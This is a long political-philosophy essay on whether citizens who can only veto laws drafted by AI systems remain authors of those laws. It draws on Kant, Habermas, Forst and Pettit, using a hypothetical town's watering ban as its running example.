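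Kant offered a test that anyone can apply. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only in secret, because public knowledge of it would rouse everyone against it. However, a law can pass this test and still be unjust. *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure* points out that under a reign of terror, a ruler can announce unjust laws openly because nobody will dare to object. Rousseau saw the same problem with treating silence as consent, and his remedy was to fix the dates of assemblies by law. Kant's autocracy has no equivalent safeguard, and the ruler alone decides whether he has applied the test correctly.

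### Deputies who can refuse

Section 52 of the *Metaphysics of Morals* seems to belong to a different theory. There Kant says that every true republic is and can only be a representative system, in which all the citizens unite and act through their delegates. He thinks Louis XVI made a serious mistake in asking the people's representatives to deal with France's debts, because sovereignty then passed to the people. Elsewhere in the book he says that citizens must assent, through their representatives, to every declaration of war, since the state would otherwise be using them as mere means, whereas in 1793 he had denied taxpayers even the right to judge whether a war was necessary.

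One can reconcile most of this by treating autocracy as temporary. Kant called the autocrat's duty to rule in a republican spirit provisional, and in section 52 he obliged rulers to move gradually towards the only rightful constitution. He let them delay reforms and set no deadline, but an unelected lawmaker who meant to stay for good would be claiming more authority than Kant gave the Prussian king.

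Kant came closest to describing a veto when he discussed limited constitutions, in which a parliament can check the government. There the people may resist the government through its deputies, but only by refusing some of the demands that the government says it needs to run the state. Kant called this negative resistance. He added that a parliament that always granted these demands would be a sure sign that the people was corrupt, its deputies venal and the government despotic. He suspected this of the British Parliament, because its members wanted posts for themselves and their relatives and the ministers could provide them. Guyer (2012) concludes that although Kant denied any right of rebellion, he could hold that a people with a parliament has genuine rights against the executive.

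These rights differ from the power Ben and Carla have. Kant's deputies can refuse what the executive asks for, and in a true republic they also make the laws. Their refusals protect a legislative authority that the people already have. If AI systems made the laws and residents could only refuse them, it is hard to see what authority those refusals would protect.

Kant's remark about corrupt parliaments also bears on Carla's thirty days. If a hundred laws in a row had passed without an objection, Kant would have suspected bribery. He was thinking of deputies with careers, whereas residents who ignore a notice about garden hoses are usually just busy. Still, a long run of unopposed laws is weak evidence that a veto works.

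### "Could have" or "has"

According to Møller, the standard interpretation is that Kant required only possible consent. People who hold this view have to explain why possible consent matters. The usual complaint about hypothetical consent is that it is not consent. If you take my bicycle without asking, I haven't agreed to it, even if I would have lent it to you. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Møller quotes, avoids the complaint by denying that Kant relied on hypothetical consent. She argues that he asked only whether everyone *could* agree, not what idealised people *would* agree to.

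The difference matters in the town because idealised residents might all choose the charge on heavy users, and a theory of hypothetical consent would then condemn the ban. Kant's test counts both rules as just, since everyone could agree to either. On O'Neill's reading, the test is a modest limit on what lawmakers may do to people, and it is fairly easy to defend. It also means that consent no longer explains why anyone must obey. For Kant, people must obey because they have a duty to live under common laws, whoever writes them.

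Gregory thinks this is too little to make people free. He follows Kleingeld, who argues that defenders of possible consent rely on Kant's earlier essays and that the later Kant wanted citizens to consent by voting through representatives. Gregory then compares a state that merely wills what its citizens could accept to a kindly slave master. The master may never mistreat his slaves, but he dominates them because he could. Having three masters who must all agree would not help. Nor would giving the slave one vote among many, since a voter controls the result only when the others are tied, like a slave whose master obeys him only if a tossed coin lands on its edge. This comparison understates a voter's influence a little in a small town where opinion is evenly split. If the other 999 voters were each as likely to say yes as no, one resident's vote would decide the ban about one time in forty.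 If each were 55 per cent likely to say yes, it would do so about once in 5,400.

Gregory concludes that Kant demanded unanimity both in the idea of the original contract and from actual voters. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant wrote that those with a vote must agree unanimously, since otherwise they would need a higher principle to settle their dispute. He then conceded that one can expect only a majority, and in a large nation only a majority of delegates. He therefore required everyone to accept the principle of majority rule. On Gregory's reading, this acceptance belongs to the original contract, so citizens are committed to it simply because they live in a state.

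This seems to bring back the problem for the 499. They voted against the ban, and they agreed to majority rule only in the contract, which is an idea and never took place. Unlike the winning voters, who actually consented to the law, they have given only the kind of consent that Gregory found insufficient for freedom.

The dispute is partly about how to translate Kant's German. Gregory's Kant requires the "unanimous" will of all, while a common English translation has "concurring." Møller objects to translating *Beistimmung*, the word for what citizens give to laws, as "consent," because Kant also used it for agreement in judgements of taste, which involves no authorisation, and had a different word, *Annehmung*, for accepting a contract. She also notes that in the passage on war Kant concludes that the people "will have to be regarded as having given its vote," which sounds more like a constraint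 on the ruler than an actual vote.

Her main argument against requiring actual assent is the example of Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who did require it. In his *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796), Fichte built on Kant's philosophy but insisted that citizens must agree to the constitution unanimously, each in an observable act at a particular time. Anyone may refuse and live outside the state. Once the citizens have agreed, they hand both the making and the execution of laws to their rulers. Fichte says that the people then no longer exists as a people, only as a collection of subjects who may gather again in an emergency. Rousseau had warned that a people that simply promises to obey would dissolve itself in this way. Fichte later asked what could make millions of people agree unanimously, and his answers included state control of trade and a national education meant to form a single German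 people.

Møller takes this as a reason to require only possible consent, as Kant did. But Fichte was led to a uniform nation by his demand for unanimity, and a town that decides by actual majority vote does not need its residents to think alike. Fichte's case is perhaps more useful as a warning about timing, because his citizens consented explicitly and unanimously but only once, and afterwards they had less say over particular laws than Carla has.

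### A lawmaker from outside

Kant wrote that the head of state alone "is not a member of the commonwealth, but its creator or preserver," and that nobody may coerce him. So an AI system's laws would not be unjust by his test merely because the system is not a citizen. The residents could examine its drafts as they would a king's, and reject an exemption for the founding families or a ban that nobody could repeal. But the drafter would choose between the ban and the charge on heavy users, as it did under Rousseau's question to voters.

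How the AI system came to apply the test would also matter. Nobody may force Kant's autocrat to apply it, so Kant had to rely on the man's character and asked for a supreme leader who was just in himself and yet a human being. It is not clear what would serve as a conscience in a machine. Perhaps it would not need one if the residents could check every draft and refuse the bad ones, but Kant never gave his subjects that power.

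Gregory takes up an example from the philosopher Rainer Forst that removes the worry about a ruler's character. In it, a machine, perhaps an AI, always wills the public purpose perfectly and issues laws that are enforced without question. The machine is nobody's private will, and every law it makes would pass the test of possible consent, so defenders of that test have trouble saying what is wrong with it. Gregory says that it would still dominate people. This is less clear than in the case of the kindly master, because the master could turn cruel tomorrow and the machine by definition could not. Gregory makes a better argument when he considers any state that supposedly cannot depart from the public purpose and asks what prevents it from doing so. If the answer is a group of programmers, then the people are subject to the programmers.

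Section 46 leads to a similar result. Kant reserved legislation for the united will because it is always possible that anyone who decides for others will wrong them. That reason does not apply to a machine that could never wrong anyone, but it applies to any machine that the residents would have to trust to be perfect.

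## Habermas: public discussion that makes those who obey the law its authors

Kant's ruler can test a law alone by asking whether a whole people could agree to it. Habermas kept the question but denied that one person could answer it for everybody, because someone who imagines what others could accept draws on his own experience and guesses at theirs. He wanted the people who will live under a norm to find out by discussion whether they could all accept it. He applied this idea to lawmaking in *Between Facts and Norms* (German 1992, English 1996).

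The title refers to two sides of law. Residents can treat the watering ban as a fact, weigh the fifty-euro fine against their tomatoes, and water at noon if the tomatoes matter more. They can also obey it because they respect how the town decided on it. In *On the Internal Relation between the Rule of Law and Democracy*, Habermas argued that a state may compel people to comply, but that its laws must always leave them able to comply out of respect. Religion and natural law once gave people reasons to respect the law. Citizens of modern states no longer share a religion, and their legislatures can change any law, so he looked for those reasons in the lawmaking procedure.

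### From valid norms to legitimate laws

A discourse, in Habermas's sense, is a discussion in which people test a disputed claim by exchanging reasons. Habermas (1999), in *Between Facts and Norms: An Author's Reflections*, wrote that it must be public and open to all, that participants must be sincere and have equal rights to speak, and that nothing may sway them except "the forceless force of the better argument." Actual discussions fall short of these conditions, but Habermas thought that people who argue seriously must presuppose them, since nobody who knew that his opponent was lying or making threats would keep treating the exchange as an argument.

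Under the discourse principle, which builds on this idea, a norm is valid only if "all persons possibly affected could agree" to it "as participants in rational discourses." The principle applies to norms of every kind and does not yet distinguish a moral rule about promises from a municipal rule about hoses.

Habermas then applied the discourse principle to law, which differs from morality. A legal community has borders, whereas morality covers everyone. Law governs only outward behaviour, because officials cannot enforce motives. Authorities enact law and can change it. Legislators also pursue goals and settle conflicts of interest, so moral reasons alone rarely decide what a statute should say. Applied to law, the discourse principle becomes the democratic principle, under which statutes are legitimate only if they "can meet with the assent of all citizens" in "a discursive process of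 legislation" that has itself "been legally constituted."

The second principle differs from the first in three ways. Citizens take the place of everyone affected, so a village downstream that depends on the same river has no automatic say in the town's rule. Law organises the discussion, with rules about who may speak and when members must vote. Flynn explains in *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy* that the range of reasons also widens. Residents may ask whether a daytime ban would save enough water, whether green gardens are part of what the town wants to be, and whether the ban is fair to everyone. Where their interests simply conflict, they may bargain under fair conditions.

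Both principles concern what people *could* accept, as Kant's test did, but Habermas also required an actual discussion, because he thought a fair procedure lets people presume that everyone could accept its result. Similarly, people presume that the verdict of a fair trial is right, though it may be wrong. If a judge skipped the trial and happened to convict the guilty man, the verdict would be correct, but nobody would be entitled to presume so. Likewise, everyone could agree to a perfect water law written by a wise outsider, so it might satisfy the discourse principle, but the town would have no democratic grounds for thinking that it did.

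Citizens almost never reach unanimity, and Habermas accepted majority rule. In an essay reprinted at the end of the book, he followed Julius Fröbel, a German democrat of the 1840s, who saw a majority decision as a pause in discussion forced by lack of time. The outvoted agree only to comply for now and keep trying to persuade the others, whereas Rousseau's outvoted citizens must admit that they were mistaken. This explains better than Rousseau or Kant why 499 residents can accept a ban that 501 imposed on them, but only if the 499 can reopen the question. In a town where only AI systems can propose a repeal, the 499 may never get a second vote, however long they argue.

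### Rights that citizens grant one another

A legally organised discussion needs participants with legal rights. Habermas asked which rights citizens would have to grant one another if they wanted to regulate their lives legitimately by law, and arrived at five kinds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

1. the greatest possible measure of equal individual liberties;
2. membership in the association of people who share the legal order;
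3. legal protection, so that people can enforce their rights;
4. equal opportunities to take part in forming political opinion and making law;
5. the living conditions that people need in order to use the other four.

He called the first three "unsaturated placeholders" because citizens have to fill them in for their own time and place. The list gives people equal liberties, but citizens must decide whether one of them is the liberty to water a garden at noon. Habermas criticised the American philosopher John Rawls for designing the basic norms of a just society "on the drafting table" and then judging society by them. Habermas thought this was the citizens' job.

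The list includes both private liberties and political rights, and philosophers have long argued about which come first. Liberals put private liberties first, to protect individuals from majorities. Republicans, in the older sense that includes Rousseau, put citizens' self-government first. Habermas claimed that the two are "co-original," meaning that neither comes first. He called a person's freedom to live as she likes within the law private autonomy, and citizens' freedom to make the law together public autonomy.

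Habermas argues that private and public autonomy are co-original because each depends on the other. Citizens can govern themselves together only through law, since they need rules for elections, parliaments and courts. Modern law treats people as holders of individual rights, who may do whatever it does not forbid. Public autonomy therefore depends on private autonomy, because citizens cannot set up a democratic procedure without creating legal persons who have some private freedom.

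Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, objected that nothing as rich as Habermas's list of rights follows from this. A legal order could give people rights, but very few, or give some people more than others. Defenders answer that Habermas had in mind the law of modern constitutional states, which already contains much more than bare rules. This reply helps, but it means that his argument assumes part of what it was meant to prove.

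The argument in the other direction matters more for a people with only a veto. Private liberties must be equal, and a law treats people equally only if it treats like cases alike, so somebody must decide which cases are alike. A nurse who works from eight in the evening to eight in the morning is free to water only in the hours that the ban forbids. The ban is worded the same for everyone, but whether it treats her equally depends on whether her shifts should count. Habermas held that the people affected must argue in public about their own needs, because until they do, legislators and judges cannot know what equal treatment means in their case.

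His main example was feminist politics. Legislators who wanted to help women passed special protections for pregnant women and mothers at work, but some of these made employers less willing to hire women and reinforced old assumptions about women's roles. Habermas concluded that women themselves had to argue over which differences between the sexes the law should recognise, because even a well-meaning legislator who settled the matter for them was likely to get it wrong.

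An AI system with access to shift rosters might well notice the nurse. It could check every household in the town and find hardships no assembly would have thought of. That would make it harder to defend Habermas's point as one about information. But the rosters do not settle whether her hours are a reason for an exemption, or whether it would be enough for a neighbour to water her garden with a can. She may say that the garden is the only place she gets daylight, and the others may or may not be persuaded. If the system asked her and changed its draft because of what she said, she would already be doing more than refusing.

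### What a no leaves out

Habermas held that people subject to law are autonomous only if they can understand themselves as both authors and addressees of its norms. He meant that their actual rights must make this understanding true. These rights let them take part in the discussion that produces the law. At a minimum, they can raise topics, introduce claims or proposals, and accept or reject other people's claims.

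In his earlier moral philosophy, Habermas adopted some rules of argument from the German legal theorist Robert Alexy. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, wishes and needs. In the town, a veto gives the residents an institutional version of the first rule but not of the other two.

Habermas thought the power to say no mattered. He used the term "communicative freedom" for a person's ability to accept or reject what others claim, and agreement means little if the person could not have refused. When someone can refuse, others have to give them reasons, or at least it makes sense to. On this account, Ben and Carla keep a power to refuse that Kant's Prussian subjects never had.

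But people can say yes or no only to a claim that somebody has already made. In an ordinary argument, they take turns making claims and responding to them. Ana proposes the ban and Ben objects. Then Ben proposes a charge on heavy users and Ana objects. Under a veto-only rule, Ben can only respond to other people's proposals, and nobody has to respond to any of his.

Ben's refusal also conveys less than it would in a conversation. He might be refusing because the hours are too strict, because the fine is too high, or because he wants the charge instead, and a count of refusals does not distinguish these reasons. In a discussion he would give his reason, and someone would have to reply to it.

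Long before *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas criticised two accounts of politics that together come close to an AI legislature with a human veto. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes them, decisionists assume that political values are mere preferences, which nobody can argue for, so leaders must pick among them and the people periodically approve or disapprove. Technocrats assume that goals such as growth or security are given, and that leaders become legitimate by following expert advice on how to reach them. Habermas objected that both accounts make public discussion superfluous, since neither allows for people changing their minds about what they want. An AI system that works out the best way to save water fills the role of the technocrats' expert, and the vote at the end is the approval decisionists describe, so combining the two accounts still leaves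 out public discussion.

### Public opinion, parliament and administration

Ten million citizens cannot hold a discussion together, though a thousand residents might. Habermas thought that Rousseau's picture of a people as one large person with one will could work, if at all, only in small communities whose members already share a way of life. His alternative is usually called the two-track model. On one track, people talk informally in associations, newspapers and protest movements. On the other, parliaments and courts discuss under legal rules and make binding decisions, which an administration then carries out.

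Suppose the drought affects a whole country. An angling club finds dead fish in a river, a hydrologist writes an article, farmers block a road, and a newspaper connects the three. None of these people can make a law, but if they convince others, they produce what Habermas called influence. Parties take up the issue because voters now care about it, parliament debates a bill, and a majority passes a statute. At this point influence has become "communicative power," a term he adapted from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that power arises when people form a common will without coercion. The statute then authorises an agency to issue permits and fines, which turns communicative power into administrative power.

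Flynn explains that Habermas wanted both tracks because each does what the other does badly. People in informal discussion are under no pressure to decide, so they can notice new problems and consider them broadly. Parliaments must decide, often without the time or contacts to notice problems early, but they can be held to a stricter standard of justification.

Citizens write the laws hardly more often in this model than in Rousseau's. Habermas wrote that public opinion cannot itself "rule" and can only steer administrative power in certain directions. Bohman, in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, says this may surprise faithful readers, who would have expected a direct defence of participatory democracy. Chen (2012), in *A Co-original Approach towards Law-Making in the Internet Age*, adds that few of us can take part in legislation at all, and would shift the emphasis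 from national lawmaking to local forums and the courts.

In the book's chapter on the public sphere, Habermas also discussed three patterns that political scientists had described in how issues reach the agenda. Officials and party leaders may raise an issue and settle it among themselves, they may raise it and then try to win the public over, or people outside the political system may raise it and force it onto the agenda. He conceded that the first two are normal, but pointed out that the great issues of the previous decades, such as nuclear weapons, environmental damage and feminism, had hardly ever come from officials or large organisations. Outsiders had pressed them, often for many years, until parliaments could no longer ignore them.

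Habermas required that citizens be able to force a topic onto the agenda when they care enough, and that officials know this, but not that citizens start most laws. This demand for initiative is quite modest, and easier to defend than a demand that everyone take part in everything. A people with only a veto does not meet even this demand, because the procedure never obliges the drafters to propose anything, however many roads the farmers block.

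### An administration that programs itself

In *Three Normative Models of Democracy*, Habermas contrasted his position with the liberal view that elections merely license politicians to govern. He argued that the democratic process not only monitors power after officials have used it but also "programs" it in advance by fixing its purposes. On this view, democracy is defective when an administration programs itself by setting its own goals, writing the laws that authorise it to pursue them, and then getting the public to approve.

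It can do this without breaking any law. A ministry prepares a bill because it has the experts and the parliament does not. The minister's party passes the bill, and the ministry's press office explains to voters why it was needed. Every official step has been followed, but the administration has influenced the public instead of the public influencing the administration. Habermas objected to this for two reasons. First, an administration is good at finding efficient means, but it has no special competence to decide which ends are worth having or who should bear the costs. Second, the approval it obtains is no longer very informative, because it reflects how well the ministry has persuaded people, not what they concluded by themselves. He had described a similar decline in his first book, on the public sphere, in which a public that had once criticised governments ends up acclaiming decisions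 that others have already made.

This may describe most governments. Habermas admitted that the real circuit of power "widely deviates" from his model. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that public reasons steer political decisions at all, and William Scheuerman has complained that Habermas never specified where in the institutions influence turns into administrative power. If they are right, a state that replaced its ministries' drafters with AI systems might lose little. That is a reason to be careful when comparing such a state with existing ones, but it does not show that a self-programming administration is good, and Habermas's model at least gives us a way to explain what is wrong with it.

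AI systems that draft laws are hard to place on either track. They do a parliament's work, but nobody elects them and they represent no party. Organisationally, they look like part of the administration or a contractor to it. For Habermas, it matters where their topics and reasons come from. In the town, software took up the water supply because a gauge showed a falling reservoir, though no resident had raised the issue. Habermas described the public sphere as a network of "sensors" that respond to problems across society, and here actual sensors do part of that work. That seems harmless for reservoirs but much less so for matters such as loneliness, police conduct or the treatment of a minority, where people have to interpret their experience before anyone can call it a problem.

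Suppose next that the systems read everything that residents publish and adjust their drafts to it. The public would then influence the law, as it should, and the residents might find more of their concerns in it than a distracted town council would have included. Whether this is enough depends on what Habermas meant by communicative power, which Flynn finds ambiguous. Habermas sometimes seems to mean the power of arguments in informal public discussion, which drafting software could in principle take up, and sometimes the power of institutions to make binding decisions after deliberating. In the 1999 essay he wrote that elected and deliberating bodies produce communicative power, which unelected software could not do however closely it followed public discussion.

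The systems, or whoever configures them, can also stop listening. Habermas described citizens as laying siege to the political system without intending to conquer it. This has some effect because politicians depend on citizens and may lose their seats if they ignore the farmers. A veto gives residents some similar leverage if the designers want the laws to pass. But it only affects whether a proposal passes, and drafters can avoid a veto by leaving an awkward subject alone.

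The defect would be clearest if the same systems also shaped what residents know about the drafts. Habermas (2006) named two conditions under which public communication can help make political decisions legitimate. The media must be independent of the powers around them, and there must be feedback between informed elites and a responsive civil society. If the drafters also wrote the summaries that Carla reads and decided which objections to show her, they would have helped produce her silence. The veto would still formally exist, but nobody could say whose judgement it expressed.

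### Forst's right to refuse, and why it is not enough

Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher in the same tradition, gave the power to refuse a more basic place than Habermas did. He argued that every person has a moral right to justification, a right to be given adequate reasons for the norms to which others subject her. *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons* cites a 2010 article in which he called this a "qualified veto right" in matters that relevantly affect a person. This description appears to give philosophical support to the arrangement in which AI systems propose and people refuse.

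According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Right to Justification*, Forst set two criteria for the reasons that can justify a moral claim. Reciprocity means nobody may claim something she denies to others, or decide for other people what their "true" interests are. Generality means everyone affected must be able to share the reasons. A veto counts only if it meets both criteria. Someone who refuses the ban because he wants more water than his neighbours has no valid veto. A single newcomer, however, can veto an exemption for the founding families, even if the other 999 residents voted for it.

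Carla needs 500 other people to use her veto but doesn't have to give reasons, whereas one person can use Forst's veto alone but must give reasons. A town that blocks a law only when a majority objects could pass the founding families' exemption year after year. The town would have a constitutional veto, but the newcomer would not have a veto in Forst's sense.

An AI system that checked every draft against the two criteria and discarded any law that someone could reasonably reject would respect at most part of the right to justification. Forst distinguished a negative side of the right, not to be subjected to an order that cannot be justified to you as a free and equal person, from a positive side, to be "an equal normative authority and an active agent of justification." A careful drafter might secure the negative side on a person's behalf but cannot secure the positive side, since a person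 is not an agent of justification if others do all the justifying. Forst added that freedom from domination includes not only an equal status with secure rights but also a say over the rights that make up that status.

He therefore demanded institutions and procedures through which those subject to the norms settle them together as equals. For Forst, a kindly authority that gives everyone all their rights still gets something wrong, because it treats people as recipients of justice. A sceptic can ask what anyone loses by this if the laws are in fact just. Forst would presumably reply that the drafter alone was never entitled to decide what is just, and that refusing bad laws is only a small part of deciding it.

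### Who writes the rights that make writing possible?

Habermas holds that laws are legitimate if citizens make them through a legally organised discussion in which everyone has equal rights. But those rights are themselves laws, so his account has trouble explaining where they come from. If citizens made them by a fair procedure, they must already have had the rights that the procedure requires, and if someone else made them, citizens did not author the most important laws they live under.

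In the town, the difficulty appears at the first assembly. Somebody had to decide who could vote there, and the assembly could not have done so, because it did not exist until that was decided. If the founders admitted only men, as Kant would have, women had no part in the decision that excluded them.

Habermas acknowledged the circle, describing a "circular process" in which the system of rights and democratic lawmaking constitute each other. Nickel (2006), in *Private and Public Autonomy Revisited*, defends him by arguing that the process is better seen as a spiral. Citizens begin with some rights, however defective, and use them to make laws, including laws that improve those rights, so each round starts from a different place. Nickel thinks this reconciles popular sovereignty with constitutional rights without any serious paradox. He thinks the alternatives are worse because a people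 with unlimited power to found a state would be a sovereign above the law, and a secular theory can no longer rely on natural rights that exist before any legal order.

Frank Michelman, an American constitutional scholar, pressed the objection further in the 1990s. To know whether a law is legitimate, we have to know whether the procedure that produced it was. That procedure consists of laws about elections, speech, property and the press, which need a legitimate procedure of their own, and so on without end. Seeing the process as a spiral explains how things may improve, but it does not obviously explain how the process could begin legitimately. Michelman also doubted whether citizens agree on enough. People who accept the same list of rights can reasonably disagree about what those rights require, as Chen notes in reporting Michelman's later work, so it is unclear that everyone could assent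 even to the basic rules.

Habermas replied in 2001 that a constitution is a project shared across generations. Later citizens continue the founders' work, judge the founding by its own principles, and correct it. The exclusion of women, for example, was a mistake by the standard of equal rights that the founders proclaimed. On this view the regress does no harm, because legitimacy comes from the continuing ability to correct the rules and does not require a perfect first assembly.

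The reply explains persuasively how people can come to own a constitution that they did not write. It is less persuasive about those who died before the constitution was corrected, and it leaves Michelman's point about disagreement largely unanswered. It also depends heavily on the people's power to start corrections. Women won the vote by demanding it for decades from legislators who had not thought of offering it. If the people can only refuse, corrections happen only when the drafters choose to make them, and a defective rule about who may refuse could stay in force forever because the people could not propose a better one.

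Forst avoids the circle by starting from the right to justification, a moral right that people have before any constitution. Nobody needs to enact it, and citizens can use it to criticise the first assembly as well as the latest. But the legitimacy of law then rests on a moral foundation, whereas Habermas wanted the democratic procedure to be the only source of legitimacy. Several critics think he needed some such foundation, and they seem to have a point, since he himself insisted that legitimate laws must not contradict basic moral principles.

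### An author that is nobody in particular

If nobody can identify a law's authors, it is fair to ask whether it has any. Habermas wrote that the "self" of a self-organising legal community disappears in "subjectless" forms of communication. Nobody decided that the drought mattered. The anglers, the hydrologist, the farmers and several hundred politicians each did something, and the resulting statute matches none of their intentions. It seems odd to tell a citizen who lost every argument, or took part in none, that she authored it.

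The objection is sharper now than it was in 1992. If authorship lies in an anonymous flow of communication, software that condenses millions of residents' comments into a draft might seem to be a more efficient version of the same thing. One such system, which drafts statements for groups that disagree, is named after Habermas. Because he gave up the idea of the people as a single author, he seems to have little ground for objecting to such software.

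Habermas's defence depends on treating the law's authorship as anonymous in a sense that the contributions to it are not. He rejected the idea of the people as one large subject with a will, so no single person or body counts as the author. But a particular hydrologist made a claim, others could ask her for evidence, and she could withdraw it. All of them had the same rights to speak and to answer. A citizen can truthfully say that the law came out of a discussion which she was entitled to enter on equal terms and can reopen. This claims less than "I wrote this," and Rousseau would probably have thought it too little. It is still more than Ben and Carla can say, since their comments may feed the software but give them no standing to ask it, or anyone else, why a remark did or did not change the draft.

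The defence is weakest for people who have equal rights but never use them. Most citizens of most democracies have never raised a topic for discussion, and they take part in lawmaking only by voting every few years and, very occasionally, complaining. Habermas can say that even an unused right matters, because officials act differently when they know that somebody might use it, but Carla could say the same of her veto. The two claims differ only in how much the unused right would allow its holder to do, so the defence depends on what a citizen gains from being able to propose laws, even if she probably never will.

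## Pettit's alternative: citizens as editors of the law

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher who teaches at Princeton and the Australian National University, is partly on Carla's side, though she never uses her veto. He thinks that citizens are free if they control the laws, and that they can control a law somebody else wrote. He agrees with the tradition that runs from Rousseau to Habermas that a person who lives at the mercy of another's will is unfree, however well the other behaves, but he disagrees about the remedy. He is the tradition's strongest rival because he shares this starting point.

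### Freedom as having no master

Pettit understands freedom as non-domination, which a person enjoys when nobody can interfere in her choices at will. Gregory's kindly slave master denies people this freedom without mistreating them, and so does a landlord who may evict his tenant whenever he likes. Although he is fond of her and has no plans to evict her, she flatters him and doesn't complain about the damp, so as to stay in his favor. *Freedom and Political Form* (Axtmann 2019) quotes Pettit's explanation that such a person depends on somebody's will "remaining a goodwill." Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, defined liberty as the absence of restraint, so he would have had to call the tenant free until she received an eviction notice.

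Interference, on the other hand, need not make anyone unfree. If you ask a friend to lock away your cigarettes and return them only on a day's notice, she interferes with you on your own terms. Pettit thinks law can work similarly. The watering ban interferes with every gardener in town, but it dominates nobody as long as the residents share control of it equally. So he needs to explain what gives people control over a law, and writing it is only one possible answer.

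Axtmann sets out the history Pettit uses to support this. Roman writers, Machiavelli, the English republicans of the 1650s and the American founders valued a share in government as a means to security against arbitrary power. Rousseau and Kant founded a second republican tradition, in which taking part in lawmaking was itself freedom. In *Popular Sovereignty and Constitutional Democracy* (2021), Pettit adds that Rousseau took from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, the idea that every state must have one supreme lawmaker answerable to nobody. Rousseau gave that position to the assembled citizens. Pettit prefers many centres of power that check one another, with none supreme.

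### Authors and editors

Pettit (2004), in *Depoliticizing Democracy*, distinguished two ideas of what democracy is for. The familiar idea is that democracy lets a people assert its collective will, much as an autonomous person gives laws to himself. Pettit prefers the idea that democracy makes governments act on the considerations that people come to accept as relevant when they argue in public. These include general prosperity, the assurance that nobody has special privileges, and complaints such as "that will make life difficult for those of us in the countryside," but not the argument that a policy would benefit one's own group at the expense of the rest.

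A government that is meant to follow such reasons can fail by overlooking a policy that they support, which Pettit calls a false negative. It can also adopt a policy that they do not support, perhaps because a faction wanted it, which he calls a false positive. Elections protect people against false negatives, because parties that want votes have to look for policies worth voting for. To guard against false positives, individuals and groups need ways to challenge government decisions and get them changed. In Pettit's terms, the people author the laws through elections and edit them through challenges.

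Pettit explains editorial control by comparing citizens with newspaper editors. Editors sometimes reject an article or have it rewritten, which he calls interventional control. More often they have inhibitory control, where the writer anticipates their reaction and tones the piece down in advance. When they print an article untouched, they still have virtual control over it, because they could have stepped in. He thinks they must take responsibility for such an article "equally with the author."

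If Carla's thirty days were a real opportunity to object, she had virtual control, and the ban is partly her responsibility even though she left the notice in a drawer. But newspaper editors do more than refuse finished articles. They commission pieces, send drafts back with notes, and stop using writers who let them down. An editor who could only reject finished articles, all by a writer she could not replace, would have very little control over what the paper covered. Pettit allows that editors who negotiate with writers often become something close to co-authors, and Carla's procedure has no room for negotiation.

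Pettit thinks that having the people author laws directly, by referendum, would make editing impossible, because a series of majority votes can produce inconsistent results even when every voter is consistent. This can happen, for example, when a town votes on three related propositions and each third of the voters has a different consistent view.

| | The reservoir will run dry | If it will run dry, the town should ban daytime watering | The town should ban daytime watering |
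|---|---|---|---|
| First third | yes | no | no |
| Second third | no | yes | no |
| Last third | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The town has now declared that the reservoir will run dry, that it should pass the ban if the reservoir will run dry, and that it should not pass the ban. Someone who wants to challenge the result has no coherent reasoning to argue against. Pettit and Christian List, a fellow philosopher, proved in 2002 that, roughly, no method of combining people's judgements can guarantee a consistent result if it must work for every pattern of opinion and treat all voters and all questions alike. A parliament or a party can notice and repair such a contradiction, but millions of scattered voters cannot. Pettit concludes that citizens who want to argue with their lawmaker need representatives, and should hold referendums only occasionally.

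This argument favours an AI drafter, which could check a thousand statutes against one another faster than any parliament and write down its reasons for each. Consistency makes a lawmaker easier to argue with, but someone must still be able to win the argument and change the law.

### Why elections are not enough

Suppose 600 gardeners elect a town council that reserves the evening's water for gardens and lets the pressure drop in the flats uphill, where the other 400 residents live. The 400 can vote, but they are outvoted every time. Pettit calls this a tyranny of the majority. The 400 depend on the gardeners' mood for their water, just as the tenant depends on her landlord's for her home. He also describes a tyranny of the elite, in which people with office, money or connections hide what they are doing and steer policy towards their own interests. Neither group is likely to lose power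 at an election for acting this way.

Pettit also worries about what politicians do to win elections. Governments favour marginal seats and would draw electoral boundaries to suit themselves if the law allowed it. In criminal justice, a policy that works well on average will sooner or later produce a terrible exception that an opponent can use. His example is the 1988 American presidential campaign, when George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over a serious crime that Willie Horton had committed while on leave from prison under a Massachusetts scheme. The state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere, but this did not help Dukakis. Pettit would hand sentencing guidelines to a commission of experts and citizens, with parliament keeping only ultimate control.

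Over the years he has named a long list of devices through which citizens, or people acting for them, can contest what government does:

- courts, administrative tribunals, human rights commissions and ombudsmen, who hear complaints from individuals and groups;
- a free press, street protest, civil disobedience, and campaigning organisations for causes such as the environment or consumer rights;
- a parliamentary opposition, which gains by exposing favours to special interests;
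- constitutional rights, a second chamber, separated powers, and the requirement that laws be public, stable and the same for all, which prevent many abuses that people would otherwise have to contest one at a time;
- consultation before a law passes, through public hearings, published drafts, advisory bodies, and deliberative polls, in which a random sample of perhaps 300 people study a question together before giving their opinions;
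- officials at arm's length from politicians, such as auditors, statisticians, electoral commissioners and central bankers.

Pettit adds that this works only where people share a stock of public reasons, can see what government is doing and why, and trust whoever judges their complaints. The last condition is hard to meet. If half a country's citizens think the courts favor the other half, a right of appeal will not reassure them.

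### Why Pettit is not defending a veto

Pettit does not defend a state in which AI systems write the laws and people refuse the bad ones, and it would not satisfy him, although his theory that people control laws by contesting them might seem to support it.

Pettit wants citizens to have both powers. In *Democracy*, Pettit (2024) objected to defining democracy as competitive elections, a definition he says goes back only to the mid-nineteenth century, but he kept open, periodic elections on his list of necessary devices. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) defined democracy by its goal of empowering ordinary people. Athens, his own model, filled most offices by lot, which might suggest that elections are dispensable if another method meets that goal. But the lot gave those offices to citizens. A legislature of AI systems has neither elections nor the lot, and its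 members don't need the people's support to keep their jobs.

Such a legislature would be most prone to false negatives, because neither a veto nor a court can address a subject the drafters leave alone, such as lead pipes in the town's old houses.

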